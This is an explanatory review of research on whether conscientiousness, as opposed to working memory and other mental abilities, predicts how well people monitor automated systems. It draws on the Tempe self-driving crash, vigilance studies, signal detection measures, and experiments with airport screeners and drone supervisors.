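# Does conscientiousness predict how well people monitor automated systems?

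## What it means to monitor an automated system, and how personality is measured

Monitoring an automated system means watching a machine do a job and stepping in when it gets something wrong. Air traffic controllers, drone operators and ships' officers do this as part of their jobs, and so does anyone who checks text or code written by an AI model. Psychologists have studied such monitoring since the 1940s, and have long asked why some people do it better than others. Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, orderly, dutiful, persistent and self-disciplined, is a likely explanation, though it is less clear whether it predicts good monitoring in practice, or does so better than intelligence or memory.

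A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what monitoring an automated system involves. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system was on its second lap of a test route. The employee behind the wheel had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands and feet close to the controls, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and that Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. A woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber relied on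 the operator to act. The operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the car hit and killed the pedestrian. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber had never reprimanded the operator, and it had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. However, she had four driving violations in ten years, the most recent for speeding. The NTSB named her failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The case raises the question of whether a more conscientious operator would have kept watching.

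### From doing a task to watching it

Brady, Shermadou and colleagues wrote *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (2020) for the US Air Force, which wanted to know whether jobs that involve working with automation require aptitudes that its entry tests miss. The paper uses a standard definition of automation: technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes.

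Monitoring an automated system may require different aptitudes from doing the job by hand, because automation removes the part of the work that kept people involved. Air traffic controllers who direct aircraft by hand know where each one is going because they sent it there. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, describe how, as automation increases, controllers stop directing traffic and instead supervise a system that does, yet are presumed to stay alert enough to take over. Researchers call the resulting problem being "out of the loop". People fail to notice that something has gone wrong, or fail to understand it quickly enough to fix it. Monitoring research deals mostly with the failure to notice.

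Noticing rare events over a long period requires vigilance, or sustained attention. The laboratory study of vigilance began with a military problem. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* recounts that Norman Mackworth set out in the 1940s to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. In his "Clock Test", a six-inch pointer moved around a blank dial in small steps, and participants had to report when it occasionally took a double step. Double steps were easy to see, but according to a National Academies account, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within half an hour and declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

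This fall in detection as a watch goes on, or the slowing of responses that often comes with it, is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, covers some 75 years of research on it. Mackworth observed that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. The review also describes a comparison with jumping spiders, which show the decrement too. People's detections fell from roughly 80% to 70% over about twelve minutes, and the spiders' fell from 57% to 40%. Personality could still play a role, since people can differ in how fast their performance declines even if everyone's does. But these findings suggest that trying harder, on its own, may help less than one would expect.

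### Failures, complacency and reliance

In Mackworth's test, the target was a movement of the pointer. For someone supervising automation, the target is an automation failure, an event that the machine misses or gets wrong and that the human is supposed to catch. In Tempe, the software failed to recognise a pedestrian and predict her path, and this would have happened whoever sat in the driver's seat.

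Reliance is the behavior of acting on a machine's output or leaving the task to it. Experimenters often score it as the share of decisions on which a participant accepts the machine's recommendation. Reliance isn't a fault in itself. The Tempe operator's job required her to let the car drive, and someone who overrules a system that is right 99 times in 100 will usually make things worse. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), reserve the word "misuse" for over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions.

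Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual error rate warrants. The NTSB defines it a little differently, as a drop in performance that results from inadequate monitoring, and considered the operator's long glances at her phone, which took up nearly a third of the trip, a typical case. The error rate matters because a person who checks a very reliable machine once an hour may be checking as often as the risk justifies and still miss a failure that happens between checks. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless one also knows how often the person checked and how often they should have. Complacency also doesn't need a long watch to develop. The operator was distracted throughout the trip, so a gradual fading of attention is not needed to explain the crash.

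In ordinary speech, complacency is a character flaw, and courts use the word that way too. In March 2025 the container ship Solong struck an anchored tanker off the English coast, killing one of the Solong's crew. The prosecution said the ship had been on a collision course for more than half an hour. According to Marine Link, the defence said the captain had tried and failed to take it off autopilot. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the sentencing judge (Baker, 2026) found a gross failure to identify the risk of collision. He also spoke of "complacency and arrogance", because the captain routinely sailed without a working bridge watch alarm, which is meant to summon help if the officer on watch stops responding. But the judge accepted that the captain had a "generally fine record" and that crews and shipowners thought well of him.

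Researchers more often treat complacency as a result of how people divide attention between competing tasks, as Parasuraman and Manzey do in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). On that account, a dutiful person with too much to do could be complacent about one display. Two accidents can't show which usage is closer to the truth, and a good employment record is not a personality score. Finding out requires many people doing the same task and a way to score them.

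### Scoring a watcher

Monitoring is usually scored with signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend wherever people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* uses the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a scan. If there is a tumour, reporting it is a hit and failing to report it is a miss. If the scan is healthy, reporting a tumour is a false alarm and reporting none is a correct rejection. When someone monitors a machine, the signal to detect is a machine error instead of a tumour.

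Hits alone are a poor score, because a watcher who reported everything would never miss. The theory assumes that every event, faulty or not, leaves the watcher with some strength of impression that something is wrong. Faulty events leave stronger impressions on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The watcher sets a cut-off and reports whatever exceeds it. That gives two quantities to estimate. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the curves, or how well the watcher can tell errors from non-errors. The criterion, written c, is where the watcher puts the cut-off. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula for sensitivity, and the criterion has a standard formula of its own:

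d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A c of zero means the watcher misses errors and raises false alarms at equal rates, while a positive c means the watcher is reluctant to report errors.

Suppose a watcher starts by catching 90% of errors and wrongly flagging 5% of good outputs. The z values are 1.282 and −1.645, which gives a sensitivity (d') of 2.93 and a criterion (c) of 0.18. An hour later, the watcher catches 75% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. The z values are 0.674 and −2.054, so d' = 2.73 and c = 0.69. The watcher has become slightly less sensitive but, mainly, less willing to report errors. The change in criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate from 90% to 78%, while the change in sensitivity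 alone would have lowered it only to 88%.

Whether the stricter criterion is a failing depends on how much harm a missed error does. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the watcher catches nine of them at the start and raises about fifty false alarms. An hour later, the watcher catches seven or eight and raises about twenty false alarms. The psychologist A. Craig proposed in the 1970s that much of the vigilance decrement consists of watchers learning how rare the targets are and reporting fewer to match, and he found strong support for this in 30 published studies.

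A person who isn't looking can miss a signal without having poor sensitivity or a strict criterion, but the formulas don't separate these causes. This limitation bears directly on the Tempe crash. The last row of this table shows a watcher whose sensitivity and criterion stay as they were at the start, but who looks away for a sixth of the time.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
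| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| An hour later | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Unchanged, but looking away a sixth of the time | 75% | 4.2% | 2.41 | 0.53 |

Researchers have argued about which of these changes causes the decrement since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion shifts, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, covered 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues objected that many modern tasks are so easy that false alarms start close to zero and have no room to fall, which makes a shift in criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that this artefact is real but rejects the idea that sensitivity never declines. A 2021 experiment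 that varied the strength of the signals found less sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses together. When another team applied the same method to a large existing dataset, the apparent loss of sensitivity turned out to be lapses.

A personality trait could affect any of these. A persistent person might keep examining each output closely late in a shift, which would maintain sensitivity. A self-disciplined person might look at their phone less often. The effect on the criterion is harder to predict, because a dutiful person might report every faint doubt, or might wait until sure to avoid bothering colleagues with false alarms. A study that counts only hits could not distinguish these possibilities.

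### Measuring personality

Most research on personality and monitoring uses the Big Five, which describes people by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Everyone has a score on each trait, and most people score near the middle.

Each trait has narrower parts, called facets. The NEO inventory, a long questionnaire by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, divides conscientiousness into six:

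- competence, the sense of being capable and effective
- order, or keeping things neat and organised
- dutifulness, or sticking to obligations
- achievement striving, or working hard toward high goals
- self-discipline, or carrying on with a task despite boredom and distraction
- deliberation, or thinking before acting

Self-discipline, one facet of conscientiousness, seems close to what monitoring requires. Achievement striving, another facet, seems less relevant, since there is little to achieve while a machine is working properly. Because the overall conscientiousness score combines these facets, two people with the same score can differ considerably on the ones that might matter for monitoring.

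Conscientiousness scores nearly always come from self-report. A typical item, from a public-domain pool that many researchers use, is "I pay attention to details", and respondents rate how well it describes them, often on a five-point scale. Shorter questionnaires ask people to rate themselves on single adjectives such as "organized" or "careless". Both kinds measure how people see themselves in general, and a person can sincerely report paying attention to details without ever having monitored a nearly blank screen for two hours.

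Traits like these are assumed to last for years, whereas a state is how a person feels and thinks during the task, such as engaged, distressed, worried or tired. The same conscientious operator may be absorbed in one session and miserable in another. Researchers measure states with questionnaires just before and after a session, and use separate questionnaires for attitudes to automation, such as trust in it. Brady and colleagues propose a causal chain in which traits influence states, states influence behaviour, and behaviour influences performance, with the working environment altering the strength of each link. If that is right, a trait can affect performance but predict it only weakly, because each step weakens the relationship. It is also unclear how stable monitoring skill itself is. Sebastiani and colleagues note that earlier vigilance studies found large differences between individuals,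 but that these differences did not hold from one task to another.

### Reading a correlation, and choosing what to predict

Studies usually report the link between a trait and performance as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, so an r of 0.2 corresponds to 4%. A correlation that small is almost no help in predicting how one particular person will do, but it does reflect a modest tendency across many people. If both measures follow bell curves, an r of 0.2 means that about 56% of people with above-average conscientiousness are also above-average monitors, compared with 44% of people with below-average conscientiousness. At r = 0.5, the figures are 67% and 33%.

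Small samples make such correlations imprecise. With 100 participants, an observed r of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.38, so two studies can seem to disagree purely by chance. Precision also suffers when failures are rare. In a session with only ten automation failures, a good observer may detect just one or two more than a mediocre one.

The answer also depends on which outcome conscientiousness is supposed to predict. One is accuracy at catching errors, measured by the share of failures a person detects and how many false alarms they raise. Another is diligence in checking, measured by how often they look at the raw data, open the source or test the machine's answer before accepting it. In Tempe, looking would probably have been enough to detect the pedestrian, who was in plain view. But a novice may examine every scan carefully and still miss a small tumour because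 they don't know what one looks like, while an expert may spot it at a glance. Conscientiousness, by definition, has more to do with how often a person checks than with what they are able to see.

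## The view that conscientious people monitor more carefully

The case for conscientiousness is an argument about effort. Watching a machine that is usually right is dull, and nobody thanks the watcher for an hour in which nothing went wrong. Conscientious people tend to carry on with a task even when it gives them little in return, so they should still be looking when the machine finally fails. The argument has three premises:

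1. Monitoring is dull and seldom brings a reward.
2. Conscientious people keep up their effort on dull, unrewarding tasks better than others do.
3. People who keep up their effort catch more errors.

If all three are true, conscientious people should catch more automation failures, though perhaps not many more. Suppose conscientiousness correlates at 0.3 with sustained effort, and sustained effort correlates at 0.3 with detection. If conscientiousness affects detection only through effort, the two correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and conscientiousness explains less than 1% of the variance in detection. The correlation would be larger if those links were stronger or if conscientiousness also improved detection in another way.

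### Boredom and persistence

*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, supports the first premise. It quotes a pilot of the Predator, a US military drone, who said the job was 90 percent "sheer boredom", and cites a 1975 study in which air traffic control operators who reported more boredom reacted more slowly. Automation also removes people from direct contact with the systems they run, and *Boredom in the Workplace*, a research review, suggests that this could make work more tedious.

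However, Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite work from 2008 showing that vigilance tasks can be demanding even though they are dull. If people miss things because they run out of capacity rather than because they stop caring, a trait that governs willingness will help less. Mackworth's finding that urging people to be attentive did not reduce the vigilance decrement is consistent with this explanation.

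The claim about rewards is true of many jobs but not of many experiments. At work, a person monitoring a machine can usually stop paying attention without consequences, because the machine is usually right. Participants in an experiment may have money at stake, as in one of the drone experiments described below, where they competed for a $250 gift card. Such a prize gives less conscientious people a reason to try, so experiments that offer one could understate how much the trait matters in an ordinary job.

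The second premise is partly true by definition, because conscientiousness includes persistence and self-discipline, and the questionnaires ask about them. This weakens some of the evidence for it. *Predicting boredom-coping at work*, based on a survey of 169 people, lists conscientiousness among the traits that predict how well people cope with boredom in their jobs. But people who describe themselves as persistent in one questionnaire will naturally describe themselves as coping with boredom in another. In *Trait Boredom*, Gorelik, Turner and colleagues (2020) tested a questionnaire on how easily people get bored. High scorers tended to be low in conscientiousness and poor at sustained attention, but they also tended to be high in neuroticism and low in extraversion, so it isn't clear which trait accounts for their poor attention.

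A more convincing test would make effort harder and see who keeps it up. Grady, Cox and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue*. They analysed data from 374 students who had played *Airport Scanner*, a mobile game in which players tap prohibited items in bags that slide across the screen. About half of the 72 bags contained one prohibited item among 5 to 15 harmless ones. Before playing, the students had rated their energy from 0 to 100 and answered nine questions about their conscientiousness. The researchers registered their main analysis before running it, but after collecting the data.

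On average, the students found 72% of the prohibited items. Among those below the median for conscientiousness, the more energetic students found more (r = 0.18). Among those above it, energy made no difference (r = −0.03). This fits the second premise, because tiredness hurt only the less conscientious students. The effect was small. In the less conscientious group, tired students found about five percentage points fewer items than energetic ones. The interaction, or how much the effect of energy depends on conscientiousness, accounted for about 1% of the variance. It was only just significant by the conventional threshold of p < 0.05 (p = 0.043), which means that chance alone would produce an interaction at least this large about 4% of the time.

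Grady and colleagues also report that more conscientious students were more accurate overall, but that result is doubtful. When a statistical model includes an interaction between two scores, the effect it gives for one score applies where the other equals zero, unless the researchers first shift the scores so that zero means average. The paper doesn't mention doing this, and its other figures suggest the scores weren't shifted. The slope for energy was 0.13 among students well below average in conscientiousness and −0.03 among those well above it, which implies a slope of about 0.05 for the average student. That is too small to be significant given the margins of error, yet the paper reports a significant overall effect of energy. If the scores weren't shifted, the "overall" effect of conscientiousness is the effect for students who rated their energy at zero, and nobody in the sample gave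 a rating below 10. Among students with average energy, conscientiousness may have made almost no difference to accuracy.

The study could also understate the trait's importance. Its participants had to complete a long series of questionnaires, and the researchers removed 22 people for failing checks that they had read the instructions. Grady and colleagues point out that the least conscientious people are the least likely to sign up, finish and pass such checks. They also cite a driving study in which conscientious people who had gone without sleep were better at resisting microsleeps, which are brief, involuntary lapses into sleep. Staying awake at the wheel is closer to monitoring than playing a game that lasts a few minutes. Together, the two studies provide some behavioural evidence for the second premise, though mainly for people who start out tired rather than for rested people who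 get bored.

### Airport screeners and missed targets

The best-known evidence that conscientious people detect more comes from airport security staff. Biggs, Clark and Mitroff (2017), in *Who should be searching?*, tested US Transportation Security Administration officers at Raleigh-Durham International Airport. Each officer searched 256 displays of 8, 16, 24 or 32 items for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Half of the displays contained a T. Officers had up to 30 seconds to press one key for "present" or another for "absent", and they received no feedback after the practice round. In a later session, they filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire.

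Officers missed an average of 29 of the 128 Ts but raised fewer than two false alarms, so the researchers used misses to measure accuracy. Among the 122 officers with complete conscientiousness scores, more conscientious officers missed fewer Ts (r = −0.25). The 95% interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, runs from −0.41 to −0.08. An officer one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness would be expected to miss about four fewer Ts. The correlation was similar for the smallest displays (−0.21) and the largest (−0.25).

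No other Big Five trait was significantly correlated with misses. The correlations for neuroticism, extraversion and openness were close to zero. Agreeableness came closer to significance, with a correlation of −0.15 and an interval from about −0.32 to 0.02. This interval overlaps so much with the one for conscientiousness that the study can't establish that one trait matters and the other doesn't.

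Some of the results suggest that conscientious officers missed fewer targets because they put in more effort. As displays get more crowded, everyone takes longer to decide that there is no T, but some people slow down much more than others, presumably because they search more thoroughly before giving up. The officers who slowed down most missed the fewest targets, and this measure predicted misses better than anything else in the study. That supports the third premise. But conscientiousness was only weakly related to this slowdown (r = 0.13, not significant). It was slightly more closely related to how much officers slowed down on displays where they did find the T (r = 0.18). When Biggs and colleagues adjusted for this second measure, the correlation between conscientiousness and misses shrank from −0.25 to −0.18, so slower searching seems to explain only part of the advantage.

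The researchers then compared officers by experience:

| | Early-career (3 years or less) | Experienced (6 years or more) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of officers | 40 | 54 |
| Correlation of conscientiousness with misses | −0.39 | −0.29 |
| Weight of conscientiousness once search speed and consistency are included | −0.29 (p = 0.02) | −0.13 (p = 0.15) |

The weights in the last row measure how much conscientiousness adds to a prediction that already accounts for how much officers slowed down on crowded displays without a T and how consistently they searched from one display to the next. Conscientiousness still contributed among early-career officers but made no significant contribution among experienced officers.

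The data don't show that personality stops mattering with experience. With groups this small, the difference between correlations of −0.39 and −0.29 could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear why conscientiousness no longer contributed significantly after adjustment for search habits. If conscientious officers develop slow, consistent search habits over the years and miss less because of them, adjusting for the habits removes the effect that the argument predicts. If the habits have some other origin, conscientiousness may be incidental. The study measured everyone once, so it can't distinguish these explanations. The comparison also favours the search habits over the questionnaire, because the researchers calculated both the habits and the misses from the same task.

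A larger problem is that this task isn't much like monitoring a machine. It involved no automation, and a T appeared half the time, whereas automation failures are usually rare. Biggs and colleagues say that conscientiousness may matter more or less when targets are rare. Each display also stayed on the screen until the officer responded or 30 seconds ran out, so an officer who looked away for a few seconds could still find the target. Someone watching a self-driving car could miss a failure in that time, and because they normally don't have to do anything, nothing prompts them to pay attention again. The study therefore tests how thoroughly people search when they have to give an answer, which is only part of what monitoring requires.

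The sample could have raised or lowered the correlation. The officers rated their own conscientiousness at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.6 among Grady's students on the same scale. If screening attracts or retains conscientious people, the correlation will be smaller among screeners than in the general population. But the researchers excluded the four officers with the worst accuracy, and only those who came to both sessions could contribute a score, so the analysis may have lost some of the least diligent people.

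### Short tests of attention

Vigilance experiments resemble monitoring more closely, because participants must keep watching a stream of events. In *The role of the Big Five personality factors in vigilance performance* (Rose, Murphy and colleagues, 2002), 96 college-aged participants completed a 12-minute vigil with events in quick succession, then rated how demanding it was and filled in a long Big Five questionnaire. More conscientious participants raised fewer false alarms (r = −0.28) and had higher sensitivity, or d' (r = 0.23). Extraverts raised slightly more false alarms (r = 0.18). Participants high in neuroticism found the task more frustrating (r = 0.24), but there was no corresponding difference in their performance.

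Neither result for conscientiousness is a correlation with hits, and sensitivity can improve through fewer false alarms alone. A watcher who continues to catch 80% of signals but cuts false alarms from 5% to 2% raises their sensitivity (d') from 2.49 to 2.90. The findings are therefore compatible with conscientious people being more careful about what they report but no better at catching signals. That care would be useful in someone who checks a machine, because each false alarm wastes time and erodes confidence in the next alarm. But the argument from effort predicts fewer misses, particularly late in the vigil, when other people's effort has faded.

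The participants described their personality after the vigil, so the experience could also have affected their answers. Someone who has just spent 12 minutes failing to concentrate may be less likely to agree that they are self-disciplined.

Lufi and Haimov (2026), in *Personality Traits and Attention in Israeli Older Adults*, found larger correlations in a smaller group of 44 people aged 65 to 75. One of their tests resembles checking a machine's output. Participants saw 450 simple sums with an answer already filled in, such as 4 × 2 = 7, and pressed one key if the answer was right and another if it was wrong. In the other, a pencil-and-paper test lasting under five minutes, they searched rows of similar characters and crossed out every letter d that had two small marks. More conscientious participants had better overall attention scores on the sums (a correlation of 0.37) and better concentration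 on the letters (0.40).

The results on the sums support the view less than the overall score suggests. Conscientiousness correlated with faster and less impulsive responses, but its correlation with the number of correct judgements was 0.27, which wasn't statistically significant. Participants judged 435 of the 450 sums correctly on average, which left little room for anyone to score well above average.

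With 44 people, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.62. The paper also has inconsistencies. Its text gives a p-value of 0.01 for conscientiousness on each test, while its table gives 0.04 and 0.05. Neuroticism appears to go with both better concentration on the letter test and a higher percentage of errors on it. The paper reports that its results hold after correcting for multiple tests, but correlations of this size in 44 people shouldn't survive such a correction. The study is weak support for the view, and few people in monitoring jobs are in the age group it studied.

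### Supervising drones for four hours

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which, unlike in those above, people monitored an automated system, and did so for long enough to get bored. Each participant spent four hours supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles on a mission to find and destroy targets. Software scheduled the vehicles' work, sometimes imperfectly, and participants needed to give input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control of Networked Unmanned Vehicles* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, describes apparently the same experiment in more detail. Thirty-nine people took part, but software failures left complete data for only 30. Participants could use their phones, read, eat, browse the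 internet and talk to one another. Researchers later used video recordings to work out when each person was watching the screen.

Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer was also the most attentive. In the MIT News article *Driving drones can be a drag*, Mary Cummings, who led the laboratory, said that participant was the person they would like to clone for such work. Hart also found that people who gave the screen their undivided attention for longer performed better, especially at keeping track of targets. So the third premise held on average.

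Some people performed well without paying constant attention. The second-best performer scored only 1% below the best, despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He regularly turned back to the screen for just long enough to provide any input the software required. Others near the top were also distracted for about a third of the time or more. This was possible partly because the system signaled some of the tasks, with a button that blinked when there was a new plan to review and written messages requesting particular actions. Someone who looks up every few minutes can respond to such prompts nearly as well as someone who never looks away. Occasional glances would not have been safe in Tempe, where the operator had only seconds to react.

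There is little evidence for the experiment's often-cited finding about personality. According to MIT News, participants completed a Big Five questionnaire, and conscientiousness was a common trait among the top performers. The article doesn't include a correlation or show how common the trait was among everyone else. If most participants were conscientious, most of the top performers would be too, even if the trait made no difference. The paper's abstract includes no result for any trait, and Hart's account of the procedure doesn't include a personality test.

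Mkrtchyan and colleagues, from the same laboratory, ran a follow-up that did report correlations. Nine students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each completed two four-hour sessions, one of which included chimes to draw their attention back to the screen. No trait correlated strongly with performance in either session, but conscientiousness had a "marginal" correlation in the session without chimes. This would make sense if the chimes reduced the need for self-discipline. However, testing five traits in two sessions gave the researchers ten chances to find a correlation. If no trait mattered and the ten tests were independent, there would still be about a 65% chance of at least one p-value below 0.10.

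The nine people in the follow-up were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in Hart's experiment. Unusual conscientiousness doesn't seem to explain their attentiveness, since their average conscientiousness was slightly below the US average, although not significantly so. They did have little tendency to get bored, according to a separate questionnaire, and they received $400 for two sessions, whereas Hart's participants received $125 for one.

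Larger experiments with automation have not found a simple advantage for conscientious people. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) found that temporary states, but not traits, predicted performance among 131 people supervising simulated drones. In *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, an experiment with 161 students, the links between traits and outcomes mostly depended on the task.

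Cummings also suggested that conscientiousness could be a disadvantage. She told MIT News that conscientious operators might suit long, quiet shifts, such as watching a nuclear reactor, but might hesitate to fire a weapon, and that it was unclear whether they would be effective in a military setting. She was speculating about combat, and the simulation had no real weapons or victims with which to test the idea. New Atlas nevertheless reported it as a result, writing that the people who scored highly on conscientiousness had hesitated the most.

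### Conscientiousness and complacency

Conscientious people might check more often or be less willing to leave decisions to the machine, even if they don't catch many more failures. Chiu, Szalma and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (2020), in which 101 students supervised several simulated drones. Those high in conscientiousness were especially likely to override the automation. But the automation was quite reliable, so overriding it may have added errors instead of catching them.

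In *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*, Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) studied 48 people using OpenMATB, an open-source computer simulation in which people handle several tasks similar to a pilot's at once. They concluded that people low in conscientiousness, high in openness or low in agreeableness were more likely to become complacent. They found no significant differences for neuroticism or extraversion.

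How much this supports the view depends on what they counted as complacency. They gave people a complacency questionnaire, measured their task performance and recorded electrical activity in their brains, but in their abstract they draw a single conclusion from all three and don't say which measure showed the personality differences. A difference in performance would be the most useful evidence, especially if less conscientious people missed more failures or took longer to respond to them. A difference in questionnaire scores would mean much less, because complacency questionnaires can measure a general disposition. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), for example, presents one that measures people's tendency to be complacent across many situations. Someone who describes themselves as careful in a personality questionnaire will probably also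 say that they keep an eye on machines, whether or not they do.

Brain recordings may show that a person was less engaged, but that person may still have checked the machine often enough. Only a record of their checks would show whether they did.

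## The view that mental ability matters more

Someone can check a machine often and still miss its mistakes. Suppose software that keeps aircraft apart leaves two of them on crossing paths. To catch the error, a controller needs a rough idea of where each aircraft should be going, has to compare it with the screen, and has to return to the screen after answering a radio call. People who emphasise mental ability argue that these tasks depend on abilities that vary between people, and that a dutiful controller without enough of them could look at the screen and miss the error.

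Working memory is the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, such as the headings of several aircraft. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems. Attention control is the ability to focus on what matters for a task and ignore distractions. People who do well on tests of one of these abilities tend to do well on tests of the others.

There is some evidence for each part of the argument. In *Individual differences in interrupted task performance* (Drews and Musters, 2015), interruptions to a navigation task impaired performance more in people with low working memory capacity, which suggests that they would also find it harder to return to a display after doing something else. Brady and colleagues suggest that people who reason well may be better at working out where an automated system is strong or weak. In *Cognitive abilities and trust calibration* (Ku,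 McLaughlin and colleagues), 111 people did arithmetic while monitoring an automated memory aid that was always right, then right 65% of the time, then always right again. Trust fell about equally in everyone when the aid began to fail, but people with better working memory and fluid intelligence regained more of it afterwards. They may have been better at keeping track of how reliable the aid was, although regaining trust in a machine isn't the same as catching its errors.

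People don't seem to keep a detailed picture of a machine's reliability by default. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three, although it would have made sense to watch the least reliable one most. They also caught fewer failures when they had more to do, which fits the idea that monitoring uses up a limited capacity. But these comparisons are between displays and workloads, so they don't show whether more able participants did better.

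Mental ability may remain important even when automation takes over much of the thinking. Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance*, explains that the operator has less to remember and decide while the machine works, but suddenly gets all of that work back when it fails, in a situation they haven't been following. Ability would therefore matter a great deal when the automation fails, though little for most of a shift.

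### When the automation gives wrong advice

In *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust*, Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin (2016) varied how much of a task the automation did and whether its advice was correct. When the automation did more of the task, it helped more if its advice was right and did more harm if its advice was wrong. The harm was greatest for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more. They may have been less inclined to check it as well as less able to recover from its mistakes.

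*The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) looked for the same protection against complacency and didn't find it. In the study, 40 students and 42 people aged 65 to 75 played a simple military simulation. On each trial, they had to find the friendly unit and the enemy unit that were closest together on a map. A table beside the map gave the distances, but on 20% of trials those distances were wrong. Participants knew the table was imperfect and could check it against the map. At the same time, they had to watch a panel of changing radio call signs and click when "Hunter-6" appeared. In half of the trials the table listed all nine possible pairs, and in the other half it listed only the best three, with its top recommendation first.

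Before the simulation, participants took a working memory test in which they solved sums while remembering a series of letters. Among the older participants, those with higher scores chose the correct pair more often. The correlation was about 0.43 with the full list and 0.34 with the short one. Both correlations are larger than those for conscientiousness in the airport study, but they are imprecise because they come from 42 people. The true value for the full list could be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.65. Working memory didn't significantly predict accuracy among the students.

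Overall accuracy is a poor measure of monitoring, however, because the table was right on four trials out of five, so someone could do well mainly by using correct information quickly. Leidheiser therefore also calculated a complacency score, which was higher for people whose accuracy dropped more when the table was wrong and who spent less time on those trials. Working memory explained only 1.3% of the variance in this score after adjustment for age. The relationship wasn't significant, and if anything people with better working memory were slightly more complacent.

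The comparison between age groups is also awkward for the view that working memory is what protects people from automation failures:

| | Students | Aged 65 to 75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average working memory score (out of 75) | 38 | 23 |
| Correct choices, full list, table right | 63% | 62% |
| Correct choices, full list, table wrong | 40% | 39% |
| Correct choices, short list, table right | 80% | 73% |
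| Correct choices, short list, table wrong | 44% | 44% |
| Time allowed per trial | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

The older group scored about one standard deviation lower on working memory, yet did just as well when the table was wrong. They had twice as long to answer, which could have made up for a weaker memory. But Textor also found that wrong advice did not hurt older adults' performance more than younger adults'.

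Still, people in Leidheiser's simulation differed widely in how well they caught errors. With the short list, some caught most of the errors and others caught very few, and accuracy on trials where the table was wrong had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Working memory doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the difference. Willingness to check could have been, but the complacency score can't be used to tell, because someone who checked the map and misjudged a distance would get the same wrong answer as someone who never looked at it.

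Other experiments are more favourable to the view. Brady and colleagues cite work by de Visser and colleagues in 2010 and Ahmed and colleagues in 2014 in which working memory predicted how well people performed with automation in a simulator. De Visser's participants were operating drones, but overall performance in such a task includes much besides catching failures. Jipp (2016), in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, had 85 people monitor automated aircraft functions and timed their responses to a first failure and to a second that followed it. People reacted more slowly to the second failure, apparently because they were still absorbed in the first. Those who scored lower on standardised tests of working memory and sustained attention were more prone to this. Greater ability could therefore plausibly help operators in an emergency with several faults at once, but missing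 the first failure out of boredom is a different problem.

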